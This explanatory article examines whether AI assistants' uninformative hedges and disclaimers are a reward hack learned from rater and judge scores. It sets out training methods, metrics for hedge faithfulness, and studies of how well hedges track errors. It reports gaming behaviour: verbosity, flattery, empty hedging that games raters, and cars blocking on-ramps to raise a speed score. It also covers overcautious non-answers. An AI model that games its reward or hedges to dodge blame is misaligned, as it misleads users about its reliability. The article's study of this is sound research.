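# Uninformative hedging as a reward hack in trained AI assistants

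## What hedges are and how assistants are trained

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably", "in most cases" or "this may not apply to you". AI assistants such as ChatGPT hedge too, sometimes even when the answer is clear. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether water boils at a lower temperature on top of Mount Everest than at sea level. It does, at about 70 °C instead of 100 °C. An assistant might reply that water can often boil at a somewhat lower temperature at altitude, that the exact figure depends on several factors, and that anyone who plans to rely on this should check a trusted source. Nothing in that reply is false, but the same caveats would fit almost any statement in physics, so the reader can't use them to judge whether this one is uncertain.

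Other hedges help the reader judge how far to trust a claim. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives two examples. In both, a user asks for an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard algorithm computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in so many programming tutorials that a model can recall it, and OpenAI counts "If I remember correctly" in front of the right hash as a minor fault. A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wants the assistant to admit that it is not sure and recommend a proper tool. If an assistant put "If I remember correctly" in front of both hashes, the user couldn't tell the recalled one from the invented one. An informative hedge changes how likely a careful reader should think the claim is to be true. An uninformative hedge appears about as often on true claims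 as on false ones, or repeats a limit the reader already knows.

Training may teach assistants to produce uninformative hedges. Developers train assistants partly on scores from human raters and from other models, and if a confident mistake lowers those scores much more than vagueness does, a model can do better by hedging everything. Researchers call behaviour a reward hack when it raises the training score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. Whether hedging is a reward hack remains open, and some of the evidence points the other way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT hedged less than its users needed, since it was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and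 never declined to answer.

### The forms hedging takes

The term "hedge" comes from linguistics. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy" and listed about sixty of them, including "sort of", "roughly" and "technically". Lakoff was mainly interested in categories. "A penguin is sort of a bird" loosens the word "bird" without expressing doubt about penguins, whereas "the animal on the rock is probably a penguin" expresses doubt about a fact. Assistants do both, but only expressions of doubt can be compared directly with how often the speaker is wrong.

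The plainest way to express such doubt is with words of probability, such as "might", "likely" and "I think". Researchers count these words using lists, which differ greatly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses twelve entries, including "seem", "perhaps" and "unclear". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of how clinicians edit AI-drafted medical notes, merges two earlier lists into 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of these terms make a sentence less certain, 46 make it more certain (such as "definitely") and 104 do neither. A figure for how often a model hedges is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which list was used.

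Limits of scope restrict a claim to certain cases, as in "on these benchmarks, our method performs better". A word list doesn't help much in identifying uninformative limits, because the same sentence can be a fair warning in one text and padding in another. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite paragraphs from scientific papers and checked each sentence against the source material the model was given. A limitation stated in the source counts as grounded, while a limit or doubt that the source doesn't support is an ungrounded qualification. Such a qualification may restrict a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them, raise a confounding factor that appears nowhere in the source, or say that some gains "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

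Standard disclaimers are attached to a topic rather than to a particular claim. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec asks for a short one on legal, medical and financial questions. In one example, a user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme. OpenAI rejects a reply that says only that the assistant is not a licensed adviser and that investment decisions depend on goals, timeline and risk tolerance. The approved reply also contains a disclaimer, but it adds that broad index funds serve most people better than single stocks and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. Users can't tell which answers are bad from a disclaimer that accompanies every answer about money. The disclaimer may still serve its purpose of sending people to a professional, and an assistant that adds it may just be following the developer's written policy.

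A vague answer is less likely to be wrong because it claims less. An assistant asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age can say "over 100" or "127", and OpenAI treats the exact figure as the mistake, since the model does not know the number that precisely. Ulmer and colleagues note that people also choose round numbers to signal that they are not committed to the exact value. "Over 100" still rules out twenty, whereas "It depends on several factors" rules out almost nothing.

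A disjunction offers two or more answers at once. An assistant might tell a birdwatcher who describes small yellow birds that they are warblers or goldfinches. If it gives warblers a 50% chance and goldfinches 30%, then "warblers" is right half the time and "warblers or goldfinches" is right 80% of the time, since no bird is both and the chances can be added. Listing more birds makes the answer less specific but more likely to be right, and a long enough list would never be wrong.

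Abstention ("I don't know") makes no claim, so it is better treated separately from hedging, though the two can be hard to distinguish in practice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Acme wants to acquire another company, and the assistant answers that it is "not really sure, and it's hard to say", and that everything is speculation. OpenAI faults this answer and prefers one that gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. The 2025 document also ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. It doesn't specify how much a hedge should count against a right answer or in favour of a wrong one. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document around five values, so the ranking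 is best read as the company's aim in 2025.

### How developers train an assistant

An assistant starts as a neural network that learns to continue text. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. The writing includes research papers, medical leaflets and forum arguments, all full of hedges, and the network learns where people tend to put them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same training on example conversations, written by people or by other models, so that the network learns to answer a question instead of merely continuing it. If the example answers carry disclaimers, the model's answers will tend to carry them too. A model can therefore learn empty hedges by imitation, before training uses any scores,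 so a high rate of hedging is not in itself evidence of a reward hack.

Scores enter with preference training. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, which most people find easier than giving marks on a consistent scale. Developers then use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard method, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

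P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so it doesn't capture why a rater chose one answer over the other. If raters choose the hedged version of an otherwise identical answer 55 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. The reward model will add that bonus whether the raters valued the hedge's candour or just liked its tone.

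In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise, as Wang and colleagues give it, is in words:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty helps to keep the assistant from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, but a small bonus can still produce a large change in behaviour. The exact solution to this problem multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that β is 0.1, that the hedged version of some answer earns the bonus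 of 0.2 points, and that the starting model gives this version 20% of the time and the plain version otherwise. Training multiplies the odds of hedged to plain, initially 1 to 4, by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model now hedges 65% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the exact solution, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a model's normal behaviour. Methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons themselves, with much the same target.

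Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use scores from other sources. A judge is a language model prompted to grade answers, often against a rubric, which is a written list of what to reward. Some rubrics mention hedging. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a judge to measure how receptive a reply is to the other person's view, and its rubric awards up to four points for hedging, with "I think" and "it depends" among the examples. Under the rubric, "empty filler with no real limit on certainty" should earn little or nothing. This exception is sensible but hard to apply, because recognizing "it depends" as filler requires knowing whether the answer really does depend on something. The paper uses this score for measurement, but a developer could train on a similar one, and a model would then earn points for empty hedges that the judge wrongly scored as informative.

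For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and gives a reward for a pass. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow because they test only the outcome, not how the model reached it. The checks also don't cover the wording around the outcome, so putting "probably" before the right number doesn't change the reward.

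### Reward hacking, and why a hedge is a candidate

All of these scores are proxies for something developers cannot measure directly, roughly whether an answer is true and useful to the person who asked. According to Wang and colleagues, reward hacking happens when training shifts a model towards answers that raise the score but serve the real aim less well. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

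Length is the familiar example. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so raters who prefer thorough answers will usually pick long ones too. A reward model trained on their choices has trouble separating thoroughness from length, and length is much easier to detect. The assistant can lengthen an answer without knowing more about the subject by restating the question, listing considerations nobody asked about and adding a summary at the end. These additions raise the score but give the user more to read for the same information. Wang and colleagues class verbosity with flattery, inflated politeness and formatting tricks as surface features that accompany high scores and are easier to produce than better reasoning.

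Hedges seem to belong on that list. Careful experts use them, so a rater will have seen them in good answers. They are short and require no knowledge, since "this may depend on context" fits on the end of nearly any sentence. They are also hard to fault. A rater can look up "127 species" and find that it is wrong, but a search will rarely disprove "estimates vary", and to mark it down the rater would have to know that the estimates agree. Liao and colleagues make the same point about qualifications with no basis in the source, which they say only make the claim harder to attack.

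Ulmer and colleagues report that people hedge more when they speak to a manager or a teacher, and a hedge spares them some of the social consequences of being wrong. The linguist Ken Hyland studied 26 molecular biology research articles for *Writing without conviction?* (1996) and argued that hedges let scientists anticipate opposition to their claims and help them state those claims precisely. But colleagues remember when a scientist never commits to anything, and they eventually stop listening. A rater who compares two answers usually sees each of them once and has no record of earlier hedging to judge them by.

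Training encourages hedging only if hedged answers score higher, and at least one rater preference works against that. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the features that reliably won raters' approval, and hedges such as "perhaps" weaken that tone. Whether scores favour hedging on balance has to be measured, and the answer could well differ between groups of raters, or between raters and judges.

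## When a hedge carries information

To check whether an assistant's hedges are informative, an evaluator can take a batch of its answers, mark each one right or wrong, and separate the hedged answers from the unhedged ones. The hedges carry information if the two groups contain different shares of wrong answers:

P(wrong | hedged) ≠ P(wrong | unhedged)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability that an answer is wrong given that it contains a hedge. If the two probabilities are equal, the hedge gives a reader no additional reason to doubt the answer.

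Suppose that two assistants answer the same 100 questions and that each gets 30 of them wrong.

| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1, hedged | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Assistant 1, unhedged | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Assistant 2, hedged | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Assistant 2, unhedged | 60 | 6 | 10% |

Assistant 1 hedges more often, but its hedges don't help a reader find errors. A reader with time to check 40 answers would find about 12 errors by checking hedged ones, no more than by picking 40 at random. With Assistant 2, the same reader could check the 40 hedged answers and find 24 of the 30 errors. The two assistants are equally accurate, and counting hedges would make Assistant 1 look more careful.

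Assistant 1 is equally likely to hedge wrong and right answers (60% of each). Assistant 2 hedges 80% of its wrong answers (24 of 30) and 23% of its right ones (16 of 70), so a wrong answer is 3.5 times as likely as a right one to carry a hedge. Before a reader sees the wording, the odds of an error are 3 to 7. When Assistant 2 hedges, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by 3.5. This gives odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% chance of error, as in the table.

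Real assistants can fall between these two. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wrong with Confidence* that a useful hedge should appear more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. They asked five models factual questions, half of which had a key detail removed, and found that 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones.

Under the formula, hedges carry information whenever hedged and unhedged answers differ in how often they are right, even if the hedged answers are right more often. In that case, a reader who took the hedges at face value would doubt the more accurate answers.

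### Accuracy, faithfulness and grounding

One standard for a hedge is whether it tracks accuracy. Others are faithfulness, meaning the hedge matches the model's own confidence, and groundedness, meaning the material given to the model supports it.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured the "marker confidence" of individual phrases such as "fairly certain". This is the share of answers containing the phrase that are correct, or 1 − P(wrong | hedged) for that phrase. The share varied between sets of questions, largely in line with the model's accuracy on each set. A user who has learned how often "fairly certain" answers are correct on one subject therefore can't assume the same rate on another.

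Measuring whether a model's hedges are faithful requires an estimate of how confident the model is. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) treat a model as confident if it gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and as unsure if its answers keep contradicting each other.

1. A judge model picks out the assertions in an answer. A reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds that he was born in 1961, "but I'm not sure", makes two.
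2. The judge gives each assertion a decisiveness from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion on the wording alone.
3. The researchers put the same question to the model 20 more times, and the judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the assertion. The model's confidence is 1 minus that share. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't contradict each other, so a model that alternates between them still counts as sure where Obama was born.
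4. The gap between decisiveness and confidence, averaged over the assertions, gives the score:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If 8 of the 20 new answers give a birth year other than 1961, the model's confidence is 0.6. A hedged answer that sounds 60% sure then scores a perfect 1, while a flat "He was born in 1961", with a decisiveness of 1, scores 0.6. If all 20 answers had agreed on 1961, the flat answer would score 1 and the hedged one 0.6, so needless hedging lowers the score as much as missing hedging does.

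A plain average of these scores would overrate some models. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it would score high just by being confident in most of its answers. The 2024 paper therefore sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and weights the bins equally to get the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1.

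*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.5 as the cMFG score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain does get that score, but one that always sounds half sure scores higher. If every answer had a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would run from almost nothing in the middle confidence bins to almost 0.5 in the outer ones and average 0.25, for a cMFG of 0.75. Because uniform hedging can score this well, an evaluator should also check that decisiveness rises with confidence.

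Eikema and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful hedge. Asked who directed the film *Anything Else* and told to express any uncertainty, a model named Woody Allen but added that it was unsure "if he was the sole director". After the researchers trained it to match its hedges to the consistency of its answers, it called Allen "very likely" the director, a phrase they reserve for confidence between 80% and 90%. The first hedge was about a side issue, so the reader couldn't tell how sure the model was of the name.

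Decisiveness depends on how people read hedging words, and people differ. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instead average the model's own confidence over all the sentences in which it uses a phrase. A model that wrote "perhaps" only when it was sure would be odd but consistent, and users could learn what it meant by the word. But most of the 13 models they tested used different phrases at similar levels of confidence, so users could learn little from the choice of phrase.

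Grounding matters most when an assistant revises or summarizes a text. Liao and colleagues compared qualifications with the paragraph a model was rewriting, and had two PhD students check 60 that the paragraph didn't support against the full papers. Both students judged 36 of them redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong, so an ungrounded qualification can still be sound.

A hedge can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two:

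- **Accuracy only.** An assistant hedges whenever a question concerns an obscure film. It makes more mistakes about obscure films, so the hedge tracks accuracy. But it gives the same director's name every time someone asks, and the notes it is working from leave no room for doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that models may learn rules of this kind, such as hedging at every rare name, without sensing their own uncertainty.
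- **Faithfulness only.** The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues imagines a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and believes them firmly. Suppose that half of the claims it is sure of are false, and half of those it wavers over are false too. If it hedges exactly when it wavers, every hedge is faithful, yet hedged and unhedged claims are wrong equally often. If the user has also supplied a reliable document that settles each point, the hedges are ungrounded as well.
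- **Grounding only.** An assistant summarizes a medical trial whose report says that only 40 patients took part. It adds "though the trial was small" to every result, including the ones it has copied wrongly. The report supports the caveat, but the caveat doesn't mark the copying errors, and the assistant would give the same figures if someone asked it 20 times.

Weather forecasters have long made a similar distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's judgement), quality (it matches the weather) and value (it helps people make decisions). Faithfulness corresponds to consistency and accuracy to quality. The argument for aiming at faithfulness is that a model can in principle always access its own confidence, but may not have access to the truth. Yona et al. (2026) call the errors a faithful model still makes "honest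 mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. How well a faithful hedge warns readers of these errors, though, depends on how closely the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

### What makes hedging a reward hack

An uninformative hedge may just be a habit the model picked up from human writing. It is a reward hack if adding it raises the training score, it does not help the reader, and training on that score caused the model to add it. This can happen without any motive on the model's part if some part of the scoring favors hedged answers and training amplifies that preference.

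These conditions adapt more general definitions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward, the thing the developer cares about. They proved that if the system can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of behaviours, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. A useful training score is therefore hackable in principle, but it doesn't follow that training will produce the hack, or that the hack will involve hedging.

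*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts behaviour as a hack when its true reward falls below that of a base policy, the behaviour that the trained system is compared against. In its example, self-driving cars are rewarded for average traffic speed and learn to block motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps stand still, and the true outcome is worse than with ordinary human drivers. For an assistant, the natural base policy is the same model before preference training.

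That standard requires a hedge to leave the reader worse off, which is stricter than requiring that it fail to help. Empty hedges usually meet the stricter test too, because they take time to read and weaken the useful ones. Suppose that training leads Assistant 2 to add hedges at random to 30 of its 60 unhedged answers, and that 3 of those 30 are wrong. It now hedges 70 answers, of which 27 are wrong. The error rate among hedged answers has fallen from 60% to 39%, so its hedges are less useful as warnings, although the assistant's knowledge hasn't changed.

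An evaluator can test fairly easily whether hedges raise the score by adding a hedge to an answer, or removing one, changing nothing else, and having the same scorer grade both versions. Liao and colleagues did this with AI reviewers by deleting only the qualifying part of each sentence. The scorer should be the one the developer uses in training, or one very like it, but outsiders seldom have access to such a scorer. If one judge scores hedged answers higher, that is only weak evidence that another company's reward model does too.

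Testing whether a hedge helps the reader requires answers of known accuracy and, ideally, an experiment with people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) placed hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. Participants' acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. Well-placed hedges can therefore help people reject errors, but showing that a particular assistant's hedges don't help would require an experiment with the hedges it actually writes.

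Causation is the hardest to establish. Comparing a model before and after preference training is a start, but developers often change several things between versions. It is better to train two copies from the same starting point and change only how hedges affect the score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write image captions, includes a suitable penalty for systematic hedging used to game the judge. A caption of 150 to 300 words may contain one to three hedges without penalty, and each further hedge multiplies the reward by the same factor below 1. If only the copy trained without the penalty hedged heavily, the score would be a likely cause. Liao and colleagues had only finished models to study and say they cannot tell which aspects of training produce the qualifications they found.

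### Five hard cases

A test of whether a hedge carries information has to hold fixed whatever the reader can already see, above all the topic. Suppose an assistant answers 100 medical questions, 30 of them wrongly, and 100 geography questions, 10 of them wrongly, and adds "consult a doctor" to all the medical answers and none of the others. The disclaimer is uninformative, because the reader already knows the question is medical, and within medicine the disclaimer doesn't separate good answers from bad. Pooling the two topics would make it seem informative, since answers with the disclaimer are wrong 30% of the time and answers without it 10%. Even an uninformative disclaimer isn't a hack if the developer deliberately trained the assistant to include it, because the score then measured what the developer wanted.

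Adding "on these benchmarks" to "our method is faster" narrows the claim from all uses to the tests that the researchers ran. The narrower claim is almost bound to be true more often, so comparing the error rates of the two sentences would reward the writer just for claiming less. A fairer test is how the phrase should change a reader's belief in the broad claim. In a press summary, the phrase could warn a reader who would otherwise assume that the method is faster everywhere. In a results section that has just named the benchmarks, it repeats a limit the reader already knows.

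Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If it puts "probably" in front of every answer, and readers take the word to mean about 70%, its wording is perfectly calibrated. The wording matches the model's accuracy on average but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues make the same point in 2026 with a fixed confidence of 60%. Forecasters would say that such a model has no resolution. The 2024 paper concludes that if developers require such a model to be calibrated, it has to hedge every answer equally.

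The definition counts the uniform "probably" as uninformative, even when the model is honest. The word does help a new user who expected the assistant to be right 95% of the time, but a single notice with the overall error rate would do the same job. Withholding doubtful answers is a poor alternative for models that can only partly recognize their errors, because it also removes correct answers that a hedge would leave available. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with a modest ability to tell its correct answers from its errors had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down from 25% to 5%.

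A hedge can carry information by warning of a rare but grave risk. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a headache is almost certainly harmless, but that one that came on within seconds needs emergency care. If 1 in 1,000 headaches has a dangerous cause, the caveat hardly changes the chance that "harmless" is wrong, so a test of that claim alone would count it as padding. But suppose 50 of the 1,000 came on within seconds, and the dangerous one is always among them. The caveat then tells users with a sudden headache that their risk is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000, and tells everyone else that their headache isn't dangerous.

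The test should therefore apply to the claim the caveat is about, which here is the chance of a dangerous cause. "Headaches can sometimes be serious" fails the test because it applies equally to all 1,000 people. A caveat that moves a probability only slightly can still be valuable, in Murphy's sense, if a mistake would do enough harm. An error rate alone doesn't measure that value.

Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", an example from Ulmer and colleagues, may have no doubt about it and just be polite. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* counts such softening as a merit because it makes the other person less inclined to argue. A polite "might" doesn't tell the reader how likely an error is, but if it makes them more willing to consider a correction, it helps them and isn't a reward hack.

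However, politeness makes sincere doubts harder to read. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that people take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the medical condition is more severe. They argue that listeners mistake the speaker's uncertainty for an attempt to break bad news gently. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* reviews further studies in which people who assumed that a speaker was being polite or cautious raised their estimates of the chance of a bad outcome. A user who reads an assistant this way will overestimate the danger whenever the assistant means "possible" literally.

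### Hedges that state liability or values

One objection to this account is that many hedges don't state probabilities. *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers* (Juanchich, Sirota and Butler, 2012) discusses the warning "it is possible that you will lose your investment". An adviser might say this to report how likely the loss is, to break the news of a probable loss tactfully, or to avoid blame if the prediction fails. Other hedges, such as "Whether to take the job depends on how much you want to live near your family", concern values and give no probability. On this view, hedges that don't state probabilities shouldn't be checked against error rates.

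The objection is right that error rates can't show whether a sentence is worth including. They show only whether it helps a reader judge if a claim is true. The definition of a reward hack therefore has a separate condition about helping the reader, and a hedge can fail that condition only if it is also useless in other ways.

Statements about values can be tested in their own way. An evaluator can ask the assistant the job question twice, once for a user who strongly wants to live near family and once for a user who doesn't care. "It depends" was informative if the advice changes, because the answer does depend on that preference, and uninformative if both users get the same advice.

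Liability is harder to defend as a reason for hedging, because the hedge protects the speaker. A developer may have good legal reasons to want that protection, but can get it from a disclaimer such as "This is not legal advice", which describes the status of the answer without weakening its claims. If an assistant is sure of a date but says "The deadline may possibly be 1 March", it understates its confidence, and the user can't tell that the doubt is only there for protection.

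## How well hedges track errors and how readers respond

When not asked to express uncertainty, AI models hedge wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones, but the difference is too small to help readers much. Sadi and colleagues measured this difference with 142 factual questions, each in two forms. For example, one form asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the other asks "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming him. Five open-weight models (ones anyone can download), including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered both forms. Their instructions asked for accurate, concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty. Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and noted which contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

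The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Leaving out replies that declined to answer or only asked for the missing detail, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 200 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Unhedged | 969 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All | 1,169 | 518 | 44.3% |

These hedges are informative, since hedged answers were wrong more often, and a gap this large across so many answers would almost never arise by chance. A reader who checked all 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers picked at random, but would miss the other 390 errors. Sadi and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.56 for the models' wording. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect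 signal scores 1.

### How much information the hedges carried

Mutual information expresses the strength of such a link in bits. It is the average amount by which seeing whether an answer is hedged reduces a reader's uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, that uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The formula gives 1 bit when p is 50%, as with a coin toss, and 0 bits when the reader is sure either way. Before looking at the wording, a reader of these answers faces a 44.3% chance of error, or 0.9907 bits of uncertainty. For a hedged answer the chance is 64.0%, which leaves 0.9427 bits, and for an unhedged one it is 40.2%, which leaves 0.9724 bits. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the mutual information:

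0.9907 − (200/1,169 × 0.9427 + 969/1,169 × 0.9724) ≈ 0.023 bits

So the hedges removed about 2% of the reader's uncertainty. Hedges from Assistant 2, the invented assistant in the previous section that hedged most of its errors, removed about a quarter (0.21 of a possible 0.88 bits).

The real figure is so low partly because hedges were rare. Five answers in six had none, and for those the reader's estimate of the error rate fell only from 44% to 40%. Bits also don't measure how useful a warning is. Someone calculating a medicine dose might well act differently on learning that the chance of error is 64%, even if few answers come with that warning.

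Some questions are visibly incomplete, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", which doesn't name the chief. A fair test should therefore look at complete and incomplete questions separately. On complete questions, about 64% of hedged answers and 35% of unhedged ones were wrong, so hedging gave 0.03 bits of information about whether an answer was wrong. On incomplete questions, where the models had to guess what was being asked about, the shares were about 64% and 49%, and hedging was less informative, at 0.01 bits. The models named the person or thing they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

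Problems with the hedging labels make these numbers less certain. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They reread the definitions, scored the hedging again, and then agreed on all 359 answers both had scored. Random mistakes in the final labels would make the link between hedges and errors look weaker than it is. The raters also grouped words such as "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so the table counts some weak hedges as unhedged.

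Sadi and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning, the text a model can generate to work through a question before it answers. They used the lowest available setting for three models and turned reasoning off for the two Gemma models. This probably affected how well the hedges tracked errors. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that the hedging of OpenAI's GPT-5 matched its accuracy substantially better with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question than with none. Hedging also varied among the five models, with Gemma 4 31B hedging 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super hedging 18%.

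### Closed models and specialist tasks

Closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, show a similar pattern. Tao, Yeh and colleagues asked several of them short factual questions from SimpleQA, a hard test. A small model trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. When the prompt contained only the question, the scores for GPT-5's answers had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and those for Claude Sonnet 4's had an AUROC of 0.62.

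The researchers then told the models to hedge when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose to 0.82, so it had usable information about its errors that its normal wording left out. GPT-5's score rose only to 0.53. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a number instead, GPT-5 scored 0.72 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.49. Whether a model can signal its errors therefore depends a good deal on how it is asked. These scores treat a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they reflect abstentions as well as hedges.

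*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions, and they did better still. The prompt asked each model to reason briefly, give a numerical confidence and put its uncertainty into words. On average, the wording separated right from wrong answers better than either the stated numbers or the probabilities the models assigned to their own text. However, a language model judged the wording, and it tended to rate answers that ignored the required format as uncertain. Small models gave many such answers, which were often wrong, so their hedging seemed to track errors better than it did.

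Matching the average error rate isn't enough. In the same test, how closely a model's wording matched its overall accuracy had almost no relation to how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. The uniform "probably" in the previous section is an extreme case, because it can match the average while giving every answer the same hedge.

*MRI-Eval* (2026) tests models on the physics of MRI scanners and on how to operate GE machines. Across 5,460 free-text answers from four models, unprompted wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model. The benchmark covers newer systems than the 2025 tests, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem persists in newer models, at least on this material.

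Wang and Zhang (2026) suggest one explanation in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. A model's expressed confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows. That would fit the jump in Claude Sonnet 4's score, since an instruction to hedge when unsure changes the style but adds no knowledge.

In risk communication, a model only has to describe numbers it is given, so it doesn't need to judge its own knowledge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, for example for a flood next year. Each model had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. A score near 1 meant that the model's phrases rose with the numbers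 and covered the whole list.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. All nine models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the spread of the estimates. Stating the relevant summary figures in the prompt didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words.

The test may exaggerate that difficulty. For an event with a chance near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates (their typical distance from the average) ranged only from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points. A careful person might call all those predictions "somewhat certain". When the researchers used a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even so, a reader who saw "somewhat uncertain" in nearly every forecast would learn little from the phrase.

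### Too few hedges or hedges in the wrong place

A model can leave most of its errors unhedged, or it can hedge often but in the wrong places. The first problem calls for more hedging and the second for better placement. In the counts from Sadi and colleagues, the five models hedged 200 answers, and the mutual information was 0.02 bits. If they had hedged twice as often but no more accurately, they would have hedged 256 wrong answers and 144 right ones, and the mutual information would have risen to about 0.06 bits. If they had instead put all 200 hedges on wrong answers, it would have risen to 0.23 bits. Better placement would therefore have added about 0.21 bits, more than five times the roughly 0.04 bits from more hedging.

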